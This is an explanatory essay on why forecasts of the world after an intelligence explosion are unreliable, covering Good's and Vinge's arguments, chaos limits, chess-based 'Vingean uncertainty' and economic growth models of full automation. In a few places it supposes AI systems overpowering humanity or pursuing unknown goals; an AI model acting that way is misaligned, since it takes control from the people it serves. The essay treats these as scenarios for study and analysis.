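# Why forecasts of what follows an intelligence explosion are unreliable, and which variables most change the outcome

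## What an intelligence explosion is, and what forecasting its aftermath involves

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress happen in months or less. It would result from a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. For most of its roughly sixty-year history, the idea interested mainly philosophers, a few mathematicians and science fiction writers. AI companies and governments now have to take a view on it because AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors.

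If the loop runs far enough, it produces superintelligence, meaning an AI system, or a population of them, that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) instead compares the system with large organisations of humans. That standard sounds more demanding, although a great many cooperating copies of a roughly human-level system might meet it. The aftermath is the state of the economy, politics and society in the years and decades after superintelligence arrives.

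### Good's argument

The standard argument comes from a British statistician, I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it is far better than the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is a kind of intellectual work.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
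4. Its successors could do the same in their turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, so long as the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The argument is weakest between its last two steps. A machine that is better than every human engineer may still be unable to improve on itself by much. If each improvement is only half as large as the one before, all the later improvements together add no more than the first, and progress levels off.

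The argument also doesn't specify how quickly the explosion would happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that capability can grow towards infinity by a finite date only if the time each generation takes shrinks towards zero. If every generation takes a year, growth can be enormous but will never reach such a point. If the generations take twelve months, then six, then three and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years, and even a small fixed gain per generation is enough. Ord finds this kind of growth harder to achieve than recent models suggest, but an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense doesn't require it.

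The loop that people most often have in mind involves only software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes it as AI systems improving the algorithms, the training data and the enhancements that developers add after training. It might go quickly, in large part because no one has to build a factory.

By late 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of AI research. Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. These figures are cited in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI whose authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Researchers still dispute whether this trend will become an intelligence explosion, because the figures are Anthropic's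 own and a lab that hands over a quarter of its work does not necessarily make progress a quarter faster.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is fairly tight, but he had much less to say about what would follow. He took an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested, not altogether seriously, that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, or 10^17 pounds. He added that this value could be positive or negative, because the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely but might also make humans redundant.

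### Date, speed and aftermath

Most discussion of an intelligence explosion is about when it starts, how fast it goes, and what the world is like afterwards. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

Most of the forecasting effort has gone into the date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), separates three things a forecaster might predict: that a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it; that people use it widely; and that it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or the balance of power. Most methods are designed to predict the first. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment before 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting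 different things.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI gets from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it in calendar time, calling a takeoff of minutes to days fast and one of decades to centuries slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measured it by economic output instead, so that a takeoff counts as slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. (A four-year doubling is growth of about 19% a year, which is slow only by comparison.) Sarma and colleagues point out that the two measures can give different results, because capabilities may advance quickly inside a laboratory while the economy outside has hardly changed. Christiano's measure also includes effects on the world, so anyone who uses it to forecast takeoff speed is already forecasting part of the aftermath.

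Suppose we knew that an intelligence explosion would begin in March 2031 and take fourteen months. We would still know rather little about 2045, because the same explosion could lead to very different futures. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a future with much longer healthy lives and enough material abundance for everyone to live in a way that today's billionaires would envy. It also describes one in which AI systems overpower humanity, and one in which whoever controls the AI systems overpowers everybody else.

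Knowing the technology as well would help less than one might think. A newsletter post about Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* conveys speed vividly by having the reader imagine everything that science and industry would produce by 2125, at the pace of the last century, arriving within ten years. But somebody who had a complete list of the twentieth century's inventions in 1900 could not have worked out from it which countries would be democracies in 2000, or how those countries would tax and spend.

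A forecast must also estimate the delay between having a technology and using it, which can't be inferred from the speed of the explosion. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues cite both cases and warn against assuming that the historical delays will hold for AI, since very capable systems might help remove the obstacles to their own use. Such systems might still be unable to do much about a planning dispute over a power station.

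MacAskill and Moorhouse make a strong case that the aftermath depends on more than alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Even perfectly obedient systems would leave open who gives the orders, what new weapons those people build, what rights digital beings have and who gets the resources of space. Some of these matters may also have to be decided early, before there is a trustworthy superintelligence to consult. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, many people who expect superintelligence think that everything depends on alignment. On this view, humanity permanently loses its power if alignment fails, and people use the AI to solve their other problems if it succeeds. That would make the aftermath much easier to forecast, because a forecaster would have only one probability to estimate.

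A forecast of the aftermath still needs the date and speed of the explosion, along with several other inputs. The date affects which companies and governments are in the lead when the explosion begins, and the speed affects how long everyone else has to respond.

### What a forecast must contain

Scoring a forecast means comparing it with what happened. For that it needs an event that later observers can agree did or did not occur, a date by which it is to occur, and a probability. Take two statements about the aftermath:

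- The world will be unrecognisable.
- The labour share falls below 30% within ten years of full automation.

Nobody could show that the first statement was wrong, because it has no date and people could argue forever over whether they recognise the world. A farmer from 1800, for example, would not recognise a modern city but would still recognise a marriage or a lawsuit. Readers can check the second statement because it concerns the labour share, which government statisticians publish. The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for work rather than for owning capital.

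Before anyone can score the second statement, the forecaster must define a test for "full automation", for instance that machines can do every job in some list of occupations more cheaply than people can. The forecaster must also fix the country and the statistical series in advance and attach a probability, say 70%. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 70% scores 0.09 if the labour share falls below the line and 0.49 if it does not, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A single score is weak evidence of skill, because 70% forecasts should fail three times in ten, and it takes many of them to tell skill from luck.

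Good's paper contains both kinds of statement, a sentence apart. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast has an event, a date and a rough probability, and it turned out wrong. He then wrote that the resulting explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", a claim that was impossible to refute in 1965 and still is. Good also expected the machine to rely on a very large artificial neural network. The leading AI systems today are very large neural networks, so he seems to have been right about the method so far, though his date was off by decades.

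A precise forecast can leave out part of what people want to know. Platforms that take forecasts on artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI, have to define it with tests that someone can check. Sarma and colleagues think that these tests are narrower and easier to pass than the broader idea implies, so the platforms' dates are probably too early for that idea. The labour share is also incomplete, since a share of 25% could mean mass poverty, or it could mean that everybody owns a good deal of capital and few people choose to work. Someone who predicts an "unrecognisable" future is making a poor forecast, but they may have in mind a change that the statistic misses.

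Forecasts on this subject are peculiar in that the events they describe could also make them impossible to score. Scoring a forecast of the labour share in 2045 requires a statistical office that still exists then, and national accounts that still mean roughly what they mean now. The forecasts that matter most are the hardest to hold anyone to, because in the worst outcomes there might be nobody left to score them.

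### Conditional forecasts

The statement about the labour share is a conditional forecast of the form "if X happens, then Y has probability p", so it is not a prediction that full automation will happen. Nearly every useful forecast of the aftermath has this form.

The attraction is that it separates disagreements which a plain forecast mixes up. Imagine two forecasters who both think that, if an intelligence explosion takes place by 2035, there is a 60% chance of a labour share below 30% in 2045, and that otherwise the chance is 5%. One of them puts the chance of an explosion by 2035 at 80% and the other puts it at 10%. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives each forecaster's overall figure for the low labour share:

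- 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49
- 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105

The two forecasts put the labour share at 49% and about 11%, but they predict the same aftermath and differ only in timing.

Conditional forecasts are also more useful to people making decisions. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who hears only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend asking how the forecast changes under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. However, a difference between conditional forecasts may not be due to the policy alone. Suppose forecasters think people are more likely to stay in control in worlds where governments impose a speed limit on AI progress, one of the measures GovAI recommends. The limit may be only part of the reason, because governments able to agree on one would probably be handling other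 things well too.

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. Forecasts that begin "if there is an intelligence explosion" therefore can't build a track record before one happens, and until then the evidence on whether anyone is good at making them has to come from forecasts about other things.

A forecast conditional on an intelligence explosion can also hide important differences, because the condition covers worlds that have almost nothing else in common. Suppose an outcome has a 95% chance in half of those worlds and a 5% chance in the other half. The conditional forecast is then 50%, which is wrong for both halves. Separate forecasts for different kinds of world are more informative, and three variables seem to account for most of the differences between them. Speed is how quickly AI gets from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence, and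 so how much time institutions have to react. Control is whether people still direct the AI systems and, if so, which people. The distribution of gains is who receives the income once machines do most of the work.

There are four main positions on how much anyone can predict about what follows an intelligence explosion. The most pessimistic is that nobody can predict anything beyond what the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called the singularity, the point past which existing models of the future stop working. The second is that economic models still apply, even if machines do the work. The third is that the goals of powerful agents, the competition between them and the laws of physics determine some outcomes regardless of the details. The fourth is that the change will be gradual enough for ordinary forecasting to work.

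## The case that the aftermath cannot be predicted

The idea of a point past which nobody can forecast began as a remark in conversation. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a discussion of how technology kept speeding up and seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. (In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved, as 1/x does at zero.) Von Neumann also made forecasts. Ulam thought that most of his guesses about the politics leading up to the Second World War, and about the fighting, were amazingly correct. But von Neumann was wrong after the war, when he thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate.

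Vinge came to the idea through fiction. He wanted to write about the first human being with amplified intelligence, and when he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's account of this opens LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and published the idea in the magazine *Omni* the following January. In the passage reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he compared the change to the centre of a black hole and complained that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

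Von Neumann had expected technology to become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable. Vinge later explained that his own reason for thinking so was different, namely that something smarter than people would be producing the technology.

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, argued that the aftermath of an intelligence explosion cannot be predicted. He described how writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future.

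Vinge used analogies with animals to explain why the aftermath cannot be predicted. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can adapt thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads, and Vinge argued that machines doing this at much higher speeds would be as far from us as we are from other animals. He also thought that most speculation about superintelligence wrongly imagined "weak" superhumanity, meaning a human-like mind running a million times faster. We can picture roughly what such a mind would do, because it would do what we would do with more time. "Strong" superhumanity would be different in kind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience.

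The view that the aftermath cannot be predicted is usually called the event horizon thesis, after the boundary around a black hole from inside which no light escapes. LessWrong defines it as the claim that the results of superintelligence will be alien and unpredictable in a way that the results of other technologies were not. *The Singularity* (Brand, 1999) quotes Stephen Hawking's remark that our ability to predict the future would break down at the centre of a black hole.

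### Two arguments and the limit that chaos sets

Analogies with dogs don't show that prediction is impossible. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, condensed Vinge's position into an argument in *Three Major Singularity Schools*. Spelled out, it has six steps:

1. Anyone who could predict every choice that a superintelligence would make could make the same choices.
2. Anyone who could make the same choices would perform as well as the superintelligence, and would in that sense be as intelligent.
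3. No human being is as intelligent as a superintelligence.
4. So no human being can predict every choice that a superintelligence would make.
5. Once superintelligence exists, its choices will shape most of what happens.
6. So no human being can predict what will happen.

The argument seems sound as far as step 4. Someone could in principle predict a chess program's moves without understanding chess by working through its calculations with pencil and paper, but they would not finish in time for the prediction to be useful. The inference from unpredictable choices to unpredictable events is doubtful.

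The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion without mentioning superintelligence. *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) is his attack on the belief that history follows laws which allow large-scale prophecy. The argument in its preface runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will only come to know later, because whoever could predict it would know it already.
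3. So nobody can predict the future course of history, so far as it depends on new knowledge.

Someone in the Stone Age who predicted the wheel in any useful detail would have invented it. Popper thought that no predictor, including a calculating machine, could foresee its own future discoveries, and this would apply to a superintelligence too.

An intelligence explosion would make Popper's problem more pressing. If a century of discoveries arrives within ten years, a ten-year forecast depends on as much unknown science as a hundred-year forecast does at the ordinary pace. But Popper's second premise only rules out knowing in advance what will be discovered. People who extrapolated the falling cost of computing did well for decades without knowing how engineers would keep it falling. Vinge relied on the same kind of curve in 1993, when he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human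 intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Popper also made an exception for predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, which covers conditional forecasts of the aftermath.

Chaos limits any predictor, however intelligent, because tiny differences at the start of a chaotic system grow exponentially. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives the example of squaring a number, subtracting 1.9, and repeating with the result. Sequences that start at 0.5 and 0.5000000001 stay close for between 40 and 50 steps, then no longer resemble each other. Measuring the starting number a million times more accurately extends the forecast from 49 steps to only 74.

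The reason is that the horizon depends on the logarithm of the error. If an error of size ε grows by a factor g at each step, it reaches some unacceptable size Δ after about

log(Δ/ε) / log(g)

steps. In this example g is about 1.74, and 1.74 multiplied by itself 25 times is roughly a million, so a millionfold gain in accuracy buys 25 more steps. Pinball is worse. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each collision, so that an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces.

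*Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that superintelligent machines would be only modestly better than people at planning. This seems too strong, because an agent that can act doesn't have to foresee everything. It can correct its course as it goes, as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by reacting to the temperature rather than forecasting the weather.

Some forecasts also remain possible in a chaotic system. In the example above, we can predict that the number will always stay between −2 and 2 without measuring the starting point precisely. Nobody can predict now who will win an election in 2044, but that would be true even if AI research stopped tomorrow.

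### Predicting the winner without the moves

Chess is a good test of Vinge's argument, because programs have been better at it than people for many years. Players measure their strength by Elo ratings, which are estimates from past results. If the stronger player's rating is d points higher, that player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a chess player rated 400 points above their opponent has an expected score of about 0.91, and one rated 800 points above has about 0.99. A spectator who plays badly can therefore be almost certain who will win and still have little idea of the next move. A wider gap makes the result more certain and, if anything, the moves harder to guess. So even if we can't predict a superintelligence's choices, we may still be able to predict what they will lead to.

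Yudkowsky calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As an agent becomes more capable, we become less confident about its actions and more confident about their outcome. LessWrong illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Suppose you assign a probability to every legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each one 5%. Suppose another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. You are exactly as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, yet you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose badly. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas RandomBlue has probably blundered.

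Two chess programs can look the same to a spectator at every move and still look very different over a whole game, because the spectator can't work out where each sequence of moves leads. With unlimited computing power, they could, and their beliefs about the moves would determine their beliefs about the result. A real spectator has to rely on separately knowing that Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win.

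### When the goal is unknown

Suppose the spectator isn't sure of that. Say there is a 50% chance that the program is trying to lose, and that it is as good at losing as at winning. With a gap of 800 points, its expected score is

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

which is what one would say about two players of equal strength. A stronger program would not make the forecast any better. If the spectator is 90% sure that the program wants to win, the expected score is about 0.89, and no amount of extra strength could raise it above 0.9.

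Vingean uncertainty is therefore useful only to someone who knows what the superintelligence is trying to do, and whether anyone will know that depends on alignment. The main exception is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, which might allow a few predictions even when the goal is unknown.

Chess is also easier to predict than the aftermath because its rules list every possible result. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. Nobody could list all the possible results of a superintelligence acting in the world.

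There may also be more than one superintelligence. When two players have the same rating, the Elo formula gives each an expected score of 0.5, however good they are. If several superintelligences of similar strength wanted incompatible things, an observer who knew all their goals might still be unable to predict which would prevail.

### What Vinge conceded

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get Vinge's claim examined properly. He invited 34 people to comment, and thirteen did. Vinge replied, and a two-week open discussion followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group enthusiastic about using technology to overcome human limits (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*).

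Most people Vinge met doubted that machines could ever match a human mind, but he noticed that these critics objected mainly to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Hanson argued that a mind capable of human-level thought could understand higher ones at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He restated his position to say that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", but added that his intuition still favoured his original, stronger claim.

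In the post *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and had little objection to a milder phrase. Later in the discussion, he complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that superhumans would bring big changes.

Saying that the aftermath is less understandable than earlier changes, rather than unknowable, is a large concession. A forecaster can do nothing about an unknowable aftermath, but can respond to a less understandable one by giving wider ranges and lower confidence. However, it would be hard to think of an outcome that would refute the milder claim.

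The stronger word also affects how people behave. Hanson thought it had become a mental block that stopped many able people from thinking past a certain point. Brand observed that haste comes to seem like a virtue once people treat the coming decades as unknowable. And if nobody could know anything about the aftermath, there would be no reason to prefer one way of starting an intelligence explosion over another. Vinge never went that far. In 1993 he compared humanity's position to that of someone starting an avalanche, who can choose the first push even if it isn't clear which push is right. He also predicted that the posthuman world would still have work for machines of only human ability.

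The comparison with animals leaves room for some prediction. On the Extropians email list in 1998, Hal Finney pointed out that insects do predict people in the few respects that their instincts cover. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans trying to catch them, and lice and cockroaches thrive around people. Finney suggested that people might similarly get a few simple things right about superintelligences. This ability would be of limited help, because a butterfly's instincts don't cover insecticide or the ploughing of a meadow, which matter more to butterflies than nets do.

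### Vinge's futures without a singularity

Vinge preferred scenarios to forecasts. In a talk, Vinge (2005) advised computing professionals to work out several credible futures and watch for symptoms of each, rather than rely on trend extrapolation or a single grand projection. Only one of his four futures contained a singularity. In the others, a failure of semiconductors brings down the world's computers, progress in computing levels off, or law enforcement becomes ubiquitous. He admitted that this method doesn't cover every surprise.

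Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, looked much further ahead. His alternatives begin with an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which nobody learns to write software that makes good use of the hardware. Large projects fail, demand for faster chips disappears, and hardware stops improving. One path from there ends in nuclear war. In another, the population settles at around 3 billion and enjoys a long golden age, according to a summary by the Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted the talk. Vinge found a third path, in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers, much more plausible than the golden age.

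Vinge still thought a singularity was the most likely future, barring catastrophe, and he said events after it would be as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". He was willing to sketch tens of thousands of years of history without superintelligence, but thought long-term planning was impractical in a future with it. Popper's argument counts against predicting either future, since people would keep learning during those tens of thousands of years. Vinge seems to have assumed that a future stays understandable as long as humans are the cleverest agents in it.

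Vinge's symptoms of an approaching singularity have held up rather well. In 1998 he wrote that he would bet on stagnation if programmers went on treating software as deterministic engineering, but that a singularity was probably on the way if the most powerful hardware came to run on unpredictable methods resembling biology. Developers now train the leading AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so on Vinge's test the evidence favours a singularity. But this was a forecast about the approach to superintelligence, and its success is no evidence that anyone can forecast the aftermath.

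### Means and ends

The case holds up as a claim about methods. Nobody should expect to predict how a superintelligence will achieve something difficult. Whether the outcome is also unpredictable depends on the circumstances. It is unpredictable if nobody knows the system's goals, or if several evenly matched systems have incompatible goals. If one system with known goals is far stronger than anything that opposes it, the broad result should be fairly predictable. Vinge's argument can't be used to predict which of these situations will arise, because that depends on what people build and how well they control it.

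Being able to predict what a superintelligence will achieve would be less reassuring than the comparison with chess suggests. A losing chess player doesn't much mind which moves led to the loss, but people would have to live with the effects of the superintelligence's methods. Suppose a government has a system whose known goal is abundant electricity, and everybody correctly predicts that it will succeed. The system might cover farmland with solar panels or build reactors offshore. Either method would meet the goal, but the choice between them would determine whether a farmer keeps the farm.

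Many of the forecasts people want, such as labour's share of income in 2045, are more like predicting how many pawns will be left at the end of a chess game than predicting the moves or the result. The Elo formula doesn't give that number, and neither player is aiming for a particular one. But a spectator knows it will be between 0 and 16 and can never go up during the game, because the rules of chess hold however clever the players are. Economists who think they can forecast part of the aftermath believe they have some rules of this kind.

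## The case that economic models still apply

The economists' rules come from scarcity. A superintelligence would still have to choose between covering a hectare with solar panels and growing wheat on it, and a chip that is busy with one calculation isn't free for another. Using a scarce resource for one purpose means giving up another, and where people still trade, that tradeoff is reflected in prices. The economist Anton Korinek reasons this way in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, from the NBER (an American research network of economists). He suggests that computers, robots and human labour may get cheaper relative to energy, food and housing, since factories can make more robots but not more land. This forecast of the aftermath doesn't depend on knowing what a superintelligence would think of.

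Economists can also say something about what a superintelligence could do without modeling it. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, suggests imagining a billion AI systems, each as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. If those systems could build some technology within a few years, a billion much smarter ones surely could too. A model of merely human-level AI therefore gives a lower bound on what superintelligence could achieve, even if Vinge was right that nobody can imagine its methods. The bound applies only to ability, because somebody would still have to want the technology for it to be built.

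Growth forecasts of this kind are conditional. Korinek and Donghyun Suh, for instance, calculated separate results for a scenario in which AI automates tasks as gradually as in past decades, and for scenarios in which transformative AI arrives in five years or in twenty. The models also assume that someone still owns things, saves and invests. Whether that will be so, and whether the owners will be human, depends on who ends up in control, which a growth model can't determine.

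### How automation enters a growth model

Since the Industrial Revolution, output per person in the richest economies has grown at a roughly constant rate, about 2% a year, and workers have received a roughly constant share of income. More machines alone could not have sustained this growth, because a second tractor is of little use without a second driver. A country can double its tractors in a few years but not its drivers, so growth has depended on technology that makes each worker more effective.

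The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Below 1, the inputs are complements and the scarce one limits output. Above 1, the plentiful input can largely replace the scarce one. At exactly 1, each input keeps a fixed share of income however abundant it becomes.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago. They divide production into many tasks. People do each task until a machine can do it, and then capital takes over. The workers move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets more labour.

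In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The automated share approaches 100%, yet growth settles at a steady rate and workers still receive about two-thirds of all income. The economist William Baumol described the mechanism in 1967. When a sector such as farming becomes very productive, its goods get so cheap that people spend a shrinking part of their income on them, and the sectors that improve slowly come to dominate the economy. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated.

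Research can have the same kind of bottleneck. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. Aghion and colleagues work out what happens when the share of automated research tasks jumps once and then stays put:

- If the elasticity between tasks is below 1, the economy gets a one-off rise in output and then returns to its old growth rate, because researchers are still scarce.
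- If it is exactly 1, growth is permanently faster. Capital, which an economy can keep accumulating, now counts for more.
- If it is above 1, growth explodes. It would do so even without the jump, which is one reason why Aghion and colleagues consider an elasticity below 1 the natural case.

Even with an elasticity below 1, growth can stay faster as long as new automation keeps coming. If machines take over every task, labor no longer limits output. Output is then A × K, where K is the stock of machines. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Output grows exponentially, and probably fast, if A is constant and reinvestment is steady. If A rises, the growth rate rises too, so the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second.

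Growth of that sort can speed up forever while output stays finite on any given date. Once machines also do all the research, Aghion and colleagues show, output can become infinite by a fixed date. In the simplest version, technology A improves according to

dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

and the number φ depends on how much harder new ideas get to find. If φ is positive and technology is growing at a rate g today, the explosion arrives after 1/(φg) years. Taking φ as 0.5, that is a century away when growth starts at 2% a year, and 20 years away when it starts at 10%. No real economy would reach infinity, so the formula is useful only for the years before the explosion. If φ is negative, growth slows down as technology advances, even with no humans involved. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing, where AI might be a better fisherman but would not change what is in the pond.

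Aghion and colleagues find that at an elasticity of exactly 1, output can become infinite even if machines do only half the tasks in production and half in research, provided that better technology raises output strongly enough.

The usual objection is that the economy would run out of natural resources. Trammell and Korinek take this seriously but think a hard limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. Owners of natural resources receive less than 5% of income, a share that isn't noticeably rising, and humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the ground as sunlight. If land and other resources keep a fixed 5% share, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by (1 − s), where s is capital's share of income. That share is about 33% now and would be 95% after full automation, so the divisor would fall from 0.67 to 0.05, and an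 economy that grows at 2% today would grow at about 27%. If resources were harder to replace than this assumes, their share of income would rise and growth would eventually slow.

### One example, three answers

Suppose an economy has two equally important kinds of task and produces one unit of each. AI then makes the first kind 100 times more abundant and leaves the second alone. The standard formula for output is

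Y = (½X^ρ + ½Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where X and Z are the amounts of the two tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of X × Z.)

| Elasticity σ | Output rises | Output if the first task became unlimited | Share of spending on the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold | 1% |
| 1 | 10-fold | unlimited | 50% |
| 2 | 30-fold | unlimited | 91% |

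The same technology doubles output or multiplies it by 30, depending on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, making AI a million times better instead of a hundred times would add only about 1% more output. Moving workers from the first task to the second would help more. If half the workers had been doing the first task and all of them switched, twice as much of the second task would get done, and total output would rise to about 4 times its original level.

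Extending AI to more tasks would raise output the most. At the same elasticity of 0.5, a 100-fold abundance in 90% of tasks raises output about 9-fold, and in 99% of tasks about 50-fold. A forecaster therefore needs to know both the elasticity and what share of tasks AI will still be unable to do, and nobody has measured either for an economy with superintelligence.

Trammell and Korinek report that the elasticity between capital and labour in today's economy is at most 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, cite an estimate by Alwyn Young of 0.4 to 0.5. These figures describe how well machines replace people given what machines can do now, so they are not suitable for direct use in a forecast of what follows an intelligence explosion. Jones and Tonetti note that once firms can change which tasks they automate, the elasticity between capital and labour no longer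 equals the elasticity between tasks. A machine that could do everything a person can would be a perfect substitute for that person, even if the tasks remained strict complements. A low estimate today is therefore good evidence that partial automation will disappoint, though it provides very little evidence about full automation.

### The range of forecasts

Published results range from almost no effect to infinite income. The lowest are ten-year projections by Daron Acemoglu and by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices. Jones and Tonetti compare the two, then give two longer projections of their own. At the high end, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments that AI could produce growth of 30% a year, which would double an economy in about two years and eight months. Erdil is also the first author of GATE, which Epoch AI published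 in 2025. GATE is an integrated assessment model, a type also used in climate economics, that follows AI development and the wider economy together. A podcast episode about GATE, *Techno prophets try macroeconomics*, links to an online version where readers can try different scenarios.

| Source | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | AI has modest effects over ten years | less than 0.1 points a year of extra productivity growth, so under 1% in all |
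| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | the same decade, with different empirical choices | 0.7 points a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, first case | automation continues as in American business since 1950 | growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, second case | the whole economy comes to resemble the computer industry | infinite income around 2060 |
| Trammell and Korinek | machines do all production, and resources keep 5% of income | growth more than ten times faster |
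| Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) | AI can replace workers across the economy | 30% a year, as a possibility |
| GATE (2025) | AI speeds up its own development | research almost fully automated within several years, then rapid growth |

The estimates in the first two rows don't assume an intelligence explosion, so they are not forecasts of what follows one. Someone who expects an explosion can accept Acemoglu's figure as an estimate of what weaker AI would do. Even so, economists' estimates for the same decade differ by a factor of seven.

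The comparison between Jones and Tonetti's two cases is the most informative because both use the same model. They first looked at past growth in the American private business sector, where they estimate that machines have improved at the tasks they do at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most growth has therefore come from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines.

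Jones and Tonetti then ran the model forwards. Growth accelerates in both cases, because automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. Tasks that machines can't yet do keep the acceleration slow, and growth explodes only in the second case, once the last of them is automated. These numbers deserve some caution, because the draft is marked preliminary and Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they themselves call "heroic".

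The high forecasts depend on AI systems counting as workers. On the podcast Hear This Idea (2024), Besiroglu discussed arguments for explosive growth. One is that the digital workforce could expand so quickly that growth might explode even if AI did not speed up technology. Another is that the models that best explain the Industrial Revolution also seem to predict an explosion from AI. This is suggestive, but a model that fits one acceleration may not fit the next. Trammell and Korinek warn that some elements of GATE and similar models are speculative.

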